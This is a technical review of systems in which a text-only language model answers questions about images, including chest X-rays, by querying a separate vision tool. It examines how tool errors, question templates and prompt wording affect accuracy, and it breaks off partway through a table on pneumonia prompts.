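# Language models that reason about images they cannot see: how errors pass from a vision tool to the answer

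## How a language model answers questions about an image it cannot see

A language model that accepts only text can answer questions about an image if a second program, the vision tool, reports on the image in text. The language model, called the reasoner, writes the questions for the vision tool and gives the final answer. The vision tool is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text as input and produces text, but it can also be a program that measures or classifies one thing. Researchers have built such systems for everyday photographs, mathematical diagrams and medical scans.

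Suppose a user asks whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. The reasoner receives the question but not the X-ray. Its first query might be whether any area near the ribs shows no lung markings. The vision tool receives only the X-ray and this query, and replies that the upper right side shows none. The reasoner reads the whole conversation, including this query and reply, before it writes again. It then sends a second query, whether a thin white line marks the edge of the right lung, and the tool replies that one does. From these two replies alone, the reasoner answers that the right lung has probably collapsed. If the tool had missed the line, the reasoner could have sent another query, but it could not have checked the image itself.

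### The loop in notation

Call the image $x$ and the user's question $Q$. The history $h_t$ is the text that the reasoner has at step $t$, which is the question followed by every earlier query and its reply:

$$h_t = (Q, (q_1, y_1), \dots, (q_{t-1}, y_{t-1}))$$

From $h_t$ the reasoner produces either a final answer or a new query $q_t$. If it produces a query, the vision tool $S$ returns

$$y_t = S(x, q_t)$$

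and the new pair extends the history to $h_{t+1}$. The loop stops when the reasoner gives an answer or when $t$ reaches a fixed limit. The notation simplifies that of Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, whose system VISTA allows at most 24 steps.

The image appears only inside $S$, so the reasoner cannot distinguish two X-rays that produce the same replies to the same queries. The tool receives neither $Q$ nor the history. Some designers instead give the tool the whole conversation, so its earlier mistakes are part of its input when it writes the next reply.

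### Three designs

In the simplest design, which has no loop, the vision tool writes one description of the image in advance and the reasoner answers from it. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) applies this design to medicine. A medical VLM describes an image in detail for an imagined physician, and the language model GPT-5.1, which receives only the description and its instructions, gives a yes-or-no diagnosis. The request for a description is general in one version and names the disease in the other, since a general description may leave out a detail the diagnosis depends on.

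Other systems let the reasoner choose its questions one at a time, as in the X-ray example. The reasoner in *SeeingEye* (2025) starts from a caption, then either answers, if its confidence is high, or requests more specific visual information. In *Clarification as Supervision* (2025), the VLM also starts by writing a full description, which it is told to do without answering the question, and then replies to requests for clarification.

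In *AMANDA* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a medical VLM supplies a caption and a first answer. Language-model agents then generate three follow-up questions per round in a fixed order, from the overall appearance of the image to the anatomy and then to specific findings. For a chest X-ray, a question about the position of the heart's outline might come before one about masses in the lower right lung. Another agent scores the current answer out of five, and the questioning ends once the score exceeds three or the rounds run out. The system stops early because Wang and colleagues observed that extra rounds could overturn initially correct answers.

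In the remaining design, the language model uses tools but also receives the image. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) describes the input of such an agent as a question plus a set of image tokens, the units into which a model converts a picture, with each tool result added to the history. One example is MedRAX, a chest X-ray agent that *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a set of X-ray tools joined to a multimodal language model. *Meissa* (2026), which reuses MedRAX's tools, reports that one returns probabilities for 14 diseases and another answers free-text questions about the image. *GAZE* (2026) reports that MedRAX has an accuracy of 63% on ChestAgent-Bench, a test for chest X-ray agents.

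Much of the clinical evidence on tool use comes from agents that receive the image, and *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) notes that the evidence on imaging agents mostly covers chest X-rays, question answering, reports and tool-assisted analysis. Findings about how often a tool errs also apply to a text-only reasoner, because the tool does the same job. Findings about how an agent handles a false reply may not, because an agent with the image can check the reply against the picture, while a text-only reasoner can check it only against other replies and general medical knowledge. An agent with the image may also discard a correct reply because it misread the picture, an error that a text-only reasoner cannot make.

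Some clinical agents have no access to images. In *CXReasonAgent*, Lee, Yoon and Choi (2026) limited a text-only reasoner to 12 diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays and gave it fixed measurement programs as tools. The tool for heart size, for instance, returns the ratio of heart width to chest width, the threshold for an enlarged heart and the resulting conclusion. In 1,946 test dialogues, between 93.7% and 99.7% of the agent's responses agreed with the reference evidence, depending on the language model used as the reasoner. Three VLMs that received the X-ray directly reached 43.1% to 57.9%. This gap is weaker evidence about diagnostic ability than it seems, because the reference evidence came from the same measurement programs that the agent used. A high score means that the reasoner reported its tools' output faithfully. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may pass on incorrect tool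 evidence and that nobody has established whether it can detect such errors.

CXReasonAgent and AMANDA both use a language model that cannot see the image, limit what it may ask, and apply it to a clinical task. This combination is unusual, and most of the systems that established the approach had only the first feature.

### From ChatCaptioner to Be My Eyes

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers*, built ChatCaptioner to write richer image descriptions. The vision tool was BLIP-2, a 2023 VLM. After a fixed opening request for a description, ChatGPT asked BLIP-2 nine questions of its own and then summarised the conversation. BLIP-2 tended to make up an answer when the image did not contain one, so its prompt told it to say when it was unsure. It did so for 147 of 1,800 questions. Human judges found 88 of these unanswerable from the image, and BLIP-2 would have answered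 another 30 wrongly. By this count, the instruction prevented 118 wrong replies, about 15% of all wrong replies, but lost 29 correct ones.

Most wrong replies still got through. In a separate evaluation, people judged about 67% of BLIP-2's replies correct, or roughly three wrong replies in a ten-question conversation, but they accepted 81% of the final captions. Unlike a yes-or-no diagnosis, a caption can leave out a doubtful detail. The judges traced 94% of the wrong captions to BLIP-2's replies.

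ChatCAD brought the idea to radiology by turning the outputs of image networks into text for a language model. In the same year, *IdealGPT* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. One model breaks the main question into simple sub-questions, a VLM answers each of them separately, and a third model uses the replies to choose an answer. If the third model writes that it is not sure, another round begins, but in the last round it must guess. On a test of commonsense reasoning about images, IdealGPT scored 50.7%, against 40.6% for the best comparable VLM working alone and 25% for chance. Models trained on that test scored up to 84%. On a sample of 500 questions, IdealGPT's accuracy rose from 49.2% with one round to 55.8% with up to four. Two newer VLMs wrote longer and more informative opening captions than BLIP-2, but these contained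 more errors, and accuracy with them fell to 51.2% and 48.4%.

Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024) returned to the describe-first design in *Prism*, mainly to measure perception and reasoning separately. They used MMStar, a general benchmark whose questions require the image. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading image-capable model at the time, scored 61.6% when it answered directly and 61% when one copy described the image and a second copy answered from the text. Splitting the task therefore barely lowered the score on this benchmark when both models were strong. When the weaker GPT-3.5 answered from GPT-4o's descriptions, the score was 48.4% if the request for a description was generic and 54.5% if it pointed to details relevant to the question.

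Qiao and colleagues also varied the reasoner while keeping the descriptions fixed. On GPT-4o's descriptions, replacing GPT-3.5 with the open model Llama-3-70B raised accuracy from 54.7% to 59.3%. On descriptions from a small VLM, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the same change left accuracy unchanged at 38.5%; the better reasoner could not make up for details that the descriptions lacked.

*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to extend strong text-only models to image questions without retraining them. It pairs a small VLM with either GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1 for conversations of up to five turns. The design differs from the loop above in two ways. Only the VLM receives the question and its answer options, so it must pass these on with a description of the image. The VLM also writes the final answer after the discussion, so it may answer wrongly even when the discussion reached the correct conclusion.

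Before testing, the researchers trained the VLM for its role on example conversations about 12,145 questions, with GPT-4o playing both parts. They kept only conversations that reached the right answer, and dropped a question if eight attempts produced none. They report that these attempts usually failed because the image was too complex or abstract to convey in text.

| System (accuracy, %) | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
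|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no image | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (the small VLM) alone | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o, with the image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

MMMU and MMMU Pro contain college-level questions from many subjects, and the other two benchmarks contain mathematics problems with diagrams. DeepSeek-R1 with a small VLM beat GPT-4o on three of the four. The last two rows are a stricter comparison because both use GPT-4o, which is labelled "GPT-4" when it has no access to the images. When GPT-4o relied on a small VLM instead of seeing the images itself, it scored 3.6 to 6.8 points lower on three benchmarks and 2.7 points higher on MathVista.

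DeepSeek-R1 paired with a small medical VLM scored 76.7% on the medical questions in MMMU, close to GPT-4o's 78.0%. These are exam questions with pictures, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 56.0% of them correctly with no image at all, so the result is weak evidence of how well the pair reads real scans.

Follow-up questions contributed little when Huang and colleagues tested them. When they allowed the VLM a single reply, the VLM and GPT-4 together lost only 0.6 to 1.8 points, whereas IdealGPT had gained more than six points from its extra rounds. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a VLM that is given the question and has learned to describe what matters probably leaves the language model less to ask about.

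### Why separate the two parts

Leading models now accept images directly, so keeping the vision tool separate from the reasoner needs a justification. The most common one is that people can inspect the evidence, since every visual fact reaches the reasoner as a sentence. You and colleagues assert that this makes it easy to find the reply or reasoning step behind a wrong answer. Two experiments give this some support. The judges of ChatCaptioner could assign blame for wrong captions, and human raters did the same for 100 wrong answers from VISTA, attributing 56% to the vision tool and 28% to the reasoner. But these people were working backwards from known failures. Neither experiment addressed the harder question of whether a doctor reading the transcript would notice a false reply in time. Lee and colleagues go further than most by drawing the measurements on the X-ray itself. They claim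 that this lets users verify a diagnosis, but they tested the agent's responses and not its users.

There is stronger evidence that the parts can be replaced. Huang and colleagues exchanged one small VLM for another and obtained similar gains, although they had to train the new one for its role first. Lee and colleagues ran the same X-ray tools with six language models. Nearly all responses still matched the tools' evidence, but the share of dialogues without a failed turn ranged from 21.1% to 74.8%, so replacing a part can still change how reliable the whole system is. Hospitals could plausibly benefit from updating a specialist tool without retraining the language model, but these experiments did not test this in a hospital.

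The gains of DeepSeek-R1 and an experiment by Qiao and colleagues also support reusing strong text models. Qiao and colleagues trained a captioning model of about two billion parameters in less than a day on eight graphics processors. With GPT-3.5 as the reasoner, it scored 43.3% on MMStar, against 34.5% for a similar small model that answered alone. The fairest comparison for DeepSeek-R1 would be a version of the same model with full training on images, but nobody could measure this, which Huang and colleagues name as a limitation. The image-capable model they used for comparison, GPT-4o, is also well behind current models, so the wins in the table do not show that a split system would beat the best single model today.

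*Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes language models that coordinate specialist tools for three-dimensional scans because the models cannot process these images directly.

### Measures of accuracy and confidence

Clinical studies rarely report accuracy alone, because a tool can be right most of the time and still miss most cases of the disease. In the examples below, a tool reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which show a collapsed lung.

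| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased cases that the tool reports as diseased | It finds 45 of the 50: 90% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy cases that it reports as healthy | It clears 855 of the other 950: 90% |
| Prevalence | Share of all cases that have the disease | 50 of 1,000: 5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of "yes" replies that are right | 45 of 140: 32% |
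| Negative predictive value | Share of "no" replies that are right | 855 of 860: 99.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | A tool that always replies "no" has 95% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy |
| Calibration error | Average gap between stated confidence and the share of replies that are right | Half the replies state 90% confidence and 70% of them are right; half state 60% and 60% are right: 10 points |

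A text-only reasoner has the tool's reply and must infer whether the disease is present, so predictive value is the most direct guide to how far it can trust that reply. Predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. In the example, a "yes" is wrong about two times in three, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If half of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, as in a balanced test set, the same tool's "yes" would be right 90% of the time. A reasoner that treats a "yes" as equally likely to be right in both settings will raise far too many false alarms where the disease is rare.

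## How question templates limit what the language model learns

The reasoner gets information about the image only from the replies, so any rule about which questions it may ask, or what form the replies take, also limits the information it can get. Designers have good reasons for such rules, since short factual replies are easier to check than long descriptions and leave the vision tool less room to pass on a guess about the final answer. However, some details never reach the reasoner because no permitted question or reply can convey them.

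### Four kinds of restriction

A designer can restrict the kinds of question, their wording, their order or the format of the answers, and can combine these restrictions freely.

Limiting the kinds of question the language model can ask rules out whole subjects. For instance, the tool might report shapes and positions but not name a disease, which leaves the diagnosis to the language model.

A question template usually fixes all the wording except one blank. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the standard question is whether a named finding is present in the X-ray, and the model must answer with one word, yes or no. The study also uses a shorter version and one that first tells the model to act as a radiologist. Fixed wording makes replies comparable across X-rays, but the reasoner learns only about the findings it names. *HalluCXR* (2026)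 uses a similar template alongside an open request to describe every visible finding. Only the open request can reveal findings that the question does not name.

A fixed order, such as the one AMANDA's agents follow, ensures that the important questions come up. But if the order is strict, the language model cannot skip a pointless question or return to a doubtful reply.

A fixed answer format limits each reply to yes or no, a single word or an option from a list. A program can easily compare such replies, but they leave out qualifications such as "probably, though the image is blurred".

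### Seven ordered questions about a chest X-ray

*Step-CoT* (Fan, Ou and colleagues, 2026) combines all four restrictions in a dataset of 10,068 chest X-rays. Every X-ray comes with the same seven questions in the same order, and each question has its own list of answers.

| Step | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is any part of the lungs abnormally light or dark? | 4: no abnormality, more opaque, less opaque, mixed |
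| 2 | How is the abnormality distributed? | 3: one place, scattered, diffuse |
| 3 | What is the main pattern? | 5: solid, hazy, net-like, cavity, nodule |
| 4 | Where is the main abnormality? | 6: upper right lobe, upper left lobe, lower lobes, both lungs, lung lining or chest wall, centre of the chest |
| 5 | What are its edges and interior like? | 4: well defined, spiky, hollow, scarred |
| 6 | Does it affect nearby structures? | 6: no effect, or one of five changes such as a collapsed lung |
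| 7 | What is the most likely diagnosis? | 9: normal, or one of eight findings |

If the first answer is "no abnormality", the questions about the abnormality's features do not apply, and their answers are "N/A". The models that Fan and colleagues trained on these questions receive the image, so the work includes restricted questions and a clinical task but no text-only reasoner. One can still infer from the lists what such a reasoner would learn.

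A designer who wanted the reasoner to make the diagnosis would drop the seventh question. The other six allow 3 × 3 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 6 = 6,480 sequences of answers for an abnormal X-ray, and one for a normal X-ray. Some patients who differ in important ways would produce the same sequence. Pneumonia in the lower left lobe and pneumonia in the lower right lobe both give "lower lobes", and the middle lobe of the right lung has no option. A second abnormality goes unreported because the fourth question covers only the main one.

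An enlarged heart appears only among the diagnoses in the seventh question. If a patient has an enlarged heart but clear lungs, a perfectly accurate tool would answer "no abnormality" to the first question. The reasoner would then receive the same replies as for a healthy person, so it would miss the condition even though every reply was true.

The right answer can be unclear even with a fixed list of options. Fan and colleagues had a language model extract the reference answers from radiologists' written reports, and a physician then checked them. When clinicians answered the same questions for 200 of the X-rays, they matched the reference answers 66% to 73% of the time on six questions and 91% on the question about nearby structures. Some of the disagreement may come from the extraction, but some probably comes from forcing varied findings into a few options.

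The ordered questions did help the models that Fan and colleagues trained. Training six image models on the intermediate answers as well raised the accuracy of their final diagnosis by 3.8 to 9.3 points. The best of the six reached 73.1%, a modest result, since about 67% of the test X-rays are normal. Their own larger model, which carries information from each answer to the next, reached 78.3%. Without this information its accuracy fell to 65.5%, so the order seems to help mainly when later answers can build on earlier ones.

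### VISTA's permitted questions

VISTA, a system by Ye and colleagues, restricts the kinds of question its text-only reasoner can ask but lets the reasoner choose their wording and order. Its images show everyday scenes.

The permitted kinds come from Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, who separated perception questions from reasoning questions. "What color is the banana?" is a perception question because the answer is visible. "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" is a reasoning question because it also requires knowledge about bananas. VISTA's tool answers six kinds of perception question:

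- whether something is present
- basic properties, such as colour
- where things are in relation to each other
- simple activities, such as looking at the camera
- what a sign or other text says
- how many of something there are

The tool may also give one short overview of the scene. It must reply "I cannot answer this question" to any query that calls for outside knowledge, several steps of reasoning, or a judgement about emotion, profession or intention. It gives a different fixed reply to ambiguous queries. The reasoner can rephrase a refused query more simply.

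VISTA gives the tool only the image and the current query, and instructs the reasoner not to reveal or paraphrase the original problem, to stop the tool from answering the whole question by a shortcut. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the question is whether some men in a photograph are assembling parts of a building. A VLM that answered directly said yes, apparently because of the scaffolding and the men's clothes. VISTA's reasoner asked what the men were doing and how they were interacting, and correctly concluded that they were not assembling anything.

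An experiment with people supports the idea that simple visual facts can be enough to answer a reasoning question about an image. Selvaraju and colleagues gave people a reasoning question and a set of perception questions with their answers, but no image. At least two of three people answered correctly for 89.3% of the reasoning questions, compared with 52% when they had no visual information. But the people who wrote the perception questions had seen the image and knew the answer to the reasoning question. A text-only reasoner has a harder task because it must work out which facts matter before it knows what the image shows.

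### How much information can get through

If a reasoner may ask five questions and each reply is yes, no or a refusal, there are 3^5 = 243 possible sequences of replies. A reasoner that always responds to the same replies in the same way can therefore distinguish at most 243 groups of images, and it must give the same answer for every image in a group. Since log₂ 243 is about 7.9, the replies carry less than 8 bits of information about the image. An uncompressed greyscale X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, takes up 8 million bits.

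The true limit may be lower. If the tool's decision to refuse depends only on the query, it refuses a given query either for every image or for none, so a refusal gives no information about the image. Each query then has at most two possible outcomes, yes or no, and the five replies can separate the images into at most 2^5 = 32 groups.

Eight bits may be enough, since a yes-or-no diagnosis needs only one bit if it is the right one. But the language model has to choose its questions without information about which details distinguish this patient from others.

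VISTA's tool can answer with a phrase or a sentence, so its replies can carry far more information than a yes or no, which carries at most one bit. A ten-word reply drawn freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could carry up to 133 bits. Limiting the subject of the questions therefore allows much more information to reach the language model than limiting the answers to yes or no.

### Why the reasoner cannot recover lost detail

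A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes the limit precise. Let $X$ be the image, $Q$ the user's question, $Z$ the transcript of queries and replies, and $A$ the final answer. A text-only reasoner produces $A$ from $Q$ and $Z$ alone. The mutual information $I(X;Z \mid Q)$ measures how much the transcript reduces uncertainty about the image for someone who already knows the question. The theorem states that

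$$I(X;A \mid Q) \le I(X;Z \mid Q)$$

The answer cannot contain more information about the image than the transcript does. The same holds for any fact about the patient that the tool can get only from the image, such as whether a lung has collapsed. This agrees with the earlier finding that a better reasoner did not raise accuracy when a weak VLM wrote the descriptions.

Under the theorem, the reasoner can still ask another question, because a new reply adds to $Z$. It can also still guess correctly. A reasoner that answers "no" because a disease is rare will usually be correct, even if the replies are useless.

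*MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality only "by analogy" to VLMs that write a description before they reason, because these models still have the image while they reason and could pick up a detail that the description left out. Descriptions that depended more on the image were still associated with better answers. On the mathematics benchmark MathVista, accuracy was about 32% for the descriptions that depended least on the image and 80% for those that depended most on it.

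The inequality gives a ceiling, not an estimate of the loss, which can be small. In *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026), four VLMs answered questions using image descriptions they had written before seeing the questions. Their average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when they answered from the image.

### VISTA's generalisation bound

Ye and colleagues also argue that a narrow channel should reduce overfitting, which is learning patterns that hold in the training examples but not in general. If few visual details reach the reasoner, it has fewer misleading ones to learn from. *Starve to Perceive* (2026) applies a similar intuition to a different design, in which a VLM gets only small, low-resolution glimpses of an image.

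To formalise the idea, Ye and colleagues assume that every reply comes from a finite set $\Sigma_\perp$, which includes the refusal. Let $T$ be the number of queries, $\hat{L}$ the average loss on the training examples and $L$ the expected loss on new ones, where the loss for each example lies between 0 and 1. Their result is

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat{L} - L]\right| \le \sqrt{2C_T}, \qquad C_T = T \ln |\Sigma_\perp|$$

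The proof starts from a bound on how much the trained reasoner's parameters $W$ depend on the replies $Z^n$ in its $n$ training examples, given their questions $Q^n$ and correct answers $Y^n$. It then replaces this quantity with the largest amount of information that the replies could hold:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\, I(W;Z^n \mid Q^n,Y^n)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \cdot n\,T \ln|\Sigma_\perp|} \;=\; \sqrt{2C_T}$$

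The number of training examples cancels, so more data does not improve the bound. The bound is also too large to be useful. With a single yes-or-no question, $C_T = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the bound is about 1.18. Two losses between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound allows any amount of overfitting. If questions can be answered yes, no or refused, the bound is 3.3 for five questions and 7.3 for VISTA's maximum of 24. It falls below 1 only if the tool always gives the same reply, so it does not limit overfitting in any useful system.

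A separate problem with the proof is that Ye and colleagues attribute its first step to Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, but that work measures a different quantity. It takes $n$ pairs of examples, picks one from each pair at random for training, and measures how well the trained model reveals which ones were picked. Knowing the questions and answers is not equivalent to knowing these pairs. A reasoner could ignore every reply and memorise the answer to each training question, which would make it perfect on those questions but useless on new ones. Once the questions and answers are known, its parameters contain no further information about the replies, so the first expression is zero and wrongly implies that the reasoner does not overfit.

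A short, fixed questionnaire can provably limit overfitting. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that if training can produce only $|\mathcal{W}|$ different models, the gap between training and test error is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln|\mathcal{W}|/n}$, which shrinks as the number of training examples $n$ grows. Suppose the questions are fixed, the final answer is yes or no, and the reasoner is just a table that assigns an answer to each sequence of replies. Three yes-or-no questions give 8 sequences and 2^8 = 256 possible tables. With VISTA's 641 training examples, the gap is then at most 0.13. Five questions that can each be answered yes, no or with a refusal give 243 sequences and 2^243 tables, and the limit weakens to 0.72. The calculation does not apply to VISTA itself, whose reasoner is a language model with billions of parameters that writes its own questions.

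A bound of this type would not cover misleading cues, because it assumes that new images resemble the training images. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for differences between the two. A narrow channel can also carry a misleading cue. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, mention pneumonia detectors that may rely on metal markers in X-rays instead of signs of disease. Whether a metal marker is visible is a legitimate perception question, and the reply needs only one bit.

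### Training and accuracy

The case for VISTA therefore rests on its experiments. Ye and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the reasoner and either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Llama-3.2-11B-Vision as the tool. They trained only the reasoner, using reinforcement learning on 641 multiple-choice questions. The reasoner held eight conversations with the tool for each question. If some of the eight led to a correct answer and others didn't, training made the reasoner more likely to repeat the successful ones.

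The researchers selected these questions to require at least two visual steps, and discarded any that at least one of three models answered correctly twice in a row without the image. A reasoner trained by copying successful conversations, rather than with reinforcement learning, scored lower than the untrained reasoner on all three benchmarks.

The main benchmark, SpuriVerse, tests resistance to misleading cues. To build it, Yang and colleagues collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. They generated images with and without the cue, and kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cues, each with one original image and ten generated ones. Ye and colleagues' percentages are consistent with testing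 on the 1,240 generated images, on which models score somewhat higher than on the originals. Random guessing scores 40.7%.

The other two benchmarks measure more ordinary abilities. MMVP contains pairs of images that look different to people but that a widely used image encoder represents as similar, and the SeedBench subset has 882 questions about everyday scenes. All scores below were obtained with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, either alone or as VISTA's tool, using the majority vote of 11 attempts.

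| Setting (accuracy, %) | SpuriVerse | MMVP | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 37.50 | 51.33 | 75.31 |
| VLM alone, reasoning step by step | 47.42 | 52.67 | 77.60 |
| VLM alone, trained on example answers | 34.84 | 50.67 | 75.67 |
| VLM alone, trained by reinforcement learning | 44.52 | 53.33 | 77.96 |
| VISTA, untrained reasoner | 46.29 | 46.67 | 68.86 |
| VISTA, trained reasoner | 53.79 | 50.00 | 76.40 |

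On SpuriVerse, the trained system scored 16.29 points higher than the VLM alone. It scored 6.37 points higher than the same VLM reasoning step by step, which is the fairer comparison. With the Llama tool, trained VISTA scored 46.53%, compared with 40.16% for the best version of that VLM alone.

Human judges also compared the reasoning of VISTA and the VLM on its own on 30 SpuriVerse questions. They found that VISTA avoided the misleading cue in 23 cases and the VLM did so in 13.

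With an untrained reasoner, the separated system scored 6.45 points lower on SeedBench and 4.66 points lower on MMVP than the VLM alone. The SeedBench losses were largest on questions that depend on how things relate. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 56.7% on interactions between objects or people and from 71% to 61% on visual reasoning, but rose from 75% to 80% on identifying objects. Each category has about 100 questions, so only the larger differences are meaningful. Training recovered most of the overall loss, but accuracy on interactions reached only 70.1%.

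Ye and colleagues tested whether the reasoner had adapted to only one tool. They took the reasoner trained with the Qwen tool and paired it with Gemma3-12B, a VLM it had never used. On SpuriVerse the pair scored 43.87%, compared with 38.87% for Gemma3 alone and 37.74% for Gemma3 with the untrained reasoner, so some of what the reasoner had learned carried over. On SeedBench, however, the pair scored 64.39%, compared with 69.41% for Gemma3 alone, so adding a trained reasoner to a new tool can also lower accuracy.

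A much simpler method may handle misleading cues as well as VISTA does. Yang and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe any misleading features in the image, then answer without relying on them. Its accuracy on the generated images rose from 41.77% to 56.94%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions also rose slightly. VISTA scored 56.37% before Ye and colleagues shuffled the answer options, which they did because more than 60% of the correct answers were option B. The two studies sampled answers differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable, and Ye and colleagues did not test such a warning. It remains unclear whether restricting the tool offers more protection than warning the VLM.

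### What the refusals contribute

To isolate the effect of the refusal rule, Ye and colleagues also tested VISTA with a tool that answered every query. The tool still did not receive the user's question or the conversation.

| Reasoner (accuracy, %) | SpuriVerse, refusals | SpuriVerse, no refusals | SeedBench, refusals | SeedBench, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.29 | 43.23 | 68.86 | 71.02 |
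| Trained | 53.79 | 51.37 | 76.40 | 77.33 |

Refusals helped on SpuriVerse but hurt on SeedBench. A plausible explanation is that a tool without the refusal rule guesses from what usually goes together, as when it infers building work from scaffolding. SpuriVerse consists of cases where such guesses fail, so blocking them helps. In ordinary scenes the guesses are mostly right, so the reasoner loses useful information when the tool refuses. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images with misleading cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on unfamiliar cues but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions.

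The effect of the refusals is small and uncertain. For the trained reasoner, the difference is about 30 questions on SpuriVerse and eight on SeedBench, and Ye and colleagues report no margins of error. The SeedBench difference could easily be chance. The untrained reasoner provides better evidence, since it shows the same pattern with larger differences on SeedBench. Even without refusals, VISTA scored 51.37% on SpuriVerse, about four points above the best result for the VLM alone. Most of its lead therefore comes from separating the two parts and training the reasoner, and less from restricting the questions.

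Refusals also make conversations longer. The trained reasoner averaged 7.3 rounds per SpuriVerse question with the rule and 6.0 without it. The tool refused 32% of the reasoner's queries, up from 18% before training. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the reasoner had no direct incentive to avoid refused questions.

The rule is only an instruction to the tool, which does not always follow it. Ye and colleagues asked people to label 100 queries as permitted or forbidden, and the tool's decisions matched these labels about 84% of the time. Of the queries that the tool answered, 86% were permitted, and it answered 93% of all permitted queries. These figures imply that people considered about 71 queries permitted and 29 forbidden, and that the tool answered roughly 11 of the 29, or more than a third.

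A reasoner can also get most of an answer through queries that the tool accepts. In one example, the question was what a man with a moustache was about to do, and the options included boarding a bus and getting off. The reasoner first queried whether he was getting on the bus, getting off or just near it, and the tool answered that he appeared to be getting off. The tool then rejected a query about what he was about to do, but it had in effect already made the decision that the reasoner is supposed to make.

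### Why expert images may differ

Ye and colleagues limited their tests to everyday scenes, where short sentences can capture most of what matters. They excluded charts, tables, and specialist mathematics and science because some of these questions, such as reading a slope from a curve, depend on the whole picture and cannot be broken down into simple facts. Others require expert knowledge, which makes it hard to tell a gap in knowledge from an error in reasoning.

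Both reasons apply to medical images. A radiologist may recognise a disease from a faint change in texture across the whole lung, which a list of objects and positions would not convey. It is also harder to separate seeing from interpreting. Seeing that a mug is red takes no special training, but identifying a hazy area as "ground-glass opacity", one of the patterns in Step-CoT's third question, does. If the tool may use such terms, it makes part of the diagnosis itself, and the reasoner has no independent way to check it. If the tool is limited to plain words such as "hazy" and "grey", several diseases may fit the same description.

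A medical tool may also be biased towards answering yes or no, and a simple answer format would pass that bias straight to the reasoner. Refusals could also be riskier than in VISTA's tests, where a lost detail meant one wrong benchmark answer, because in a clinic that detail could be the only sign of a disease. Ye and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept for more complex domains, and its results do not establish whether a refusal rule would help or harm patients.

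## How wording and answer format change a medical vision tool's replies

The limits in the previous section would apply even to a vision tool that never made a mistake. Real tools can also give different replies about the same image when the wording of the question or the permitted form of the answer changes. A text-only reasoner is unlikely to detect this, since it usually receives one reply to one wording. Most of the studies below use restricted questions and clinical images. All of them test models alone, so any claim about what a text-only reasoner would do with the replies is an inference.

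### Six ways to ask about pneumonia

In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin and colleagues put six versions of the same question to four small VLMs. Gemma and LLaVA are general models, and MedGemma and LLaVA-Med are their medical counterparts. The models had to recognise brain tumours on MRI scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays, skin cancer in magnified photographs and breast cancer in tissue samples. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without. The researchers asked each version with and without an instruction to answer in one word, which produced 19,200 replies. GPT-5.1 sorted these into correct, incorrect and refused, counting any reply that did not clearly commit to an answer as a refusal. The models ran without random sampling, so differences between a model's replies to the same image come from the wording.

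The table gives the number of correct one-word replies for the 100 chest X-rays, with refusals in brackets.

| Question | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia B) No pneumonia | 56 (6) | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| A) No pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 52 (1) | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Is this image normal? | 56 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Is this image abnormal? | 51 (10) | 68 | 50 | 50 |
| Does it contain pneumonia? (with a list of signs) | 41 (45) | 76 | 55 | 50 |
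| Does it contain pneumonia? | 15 (84) | 72 (1) | 64 | 50 |

Reversing the two options raised MedGemma's score from 56 to 75. The published F1 scores make it possible to work out which replies changed. If $TP$ is the number of pneumonia cases that a model identified and $E$ the number of wrong replies, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E}$$

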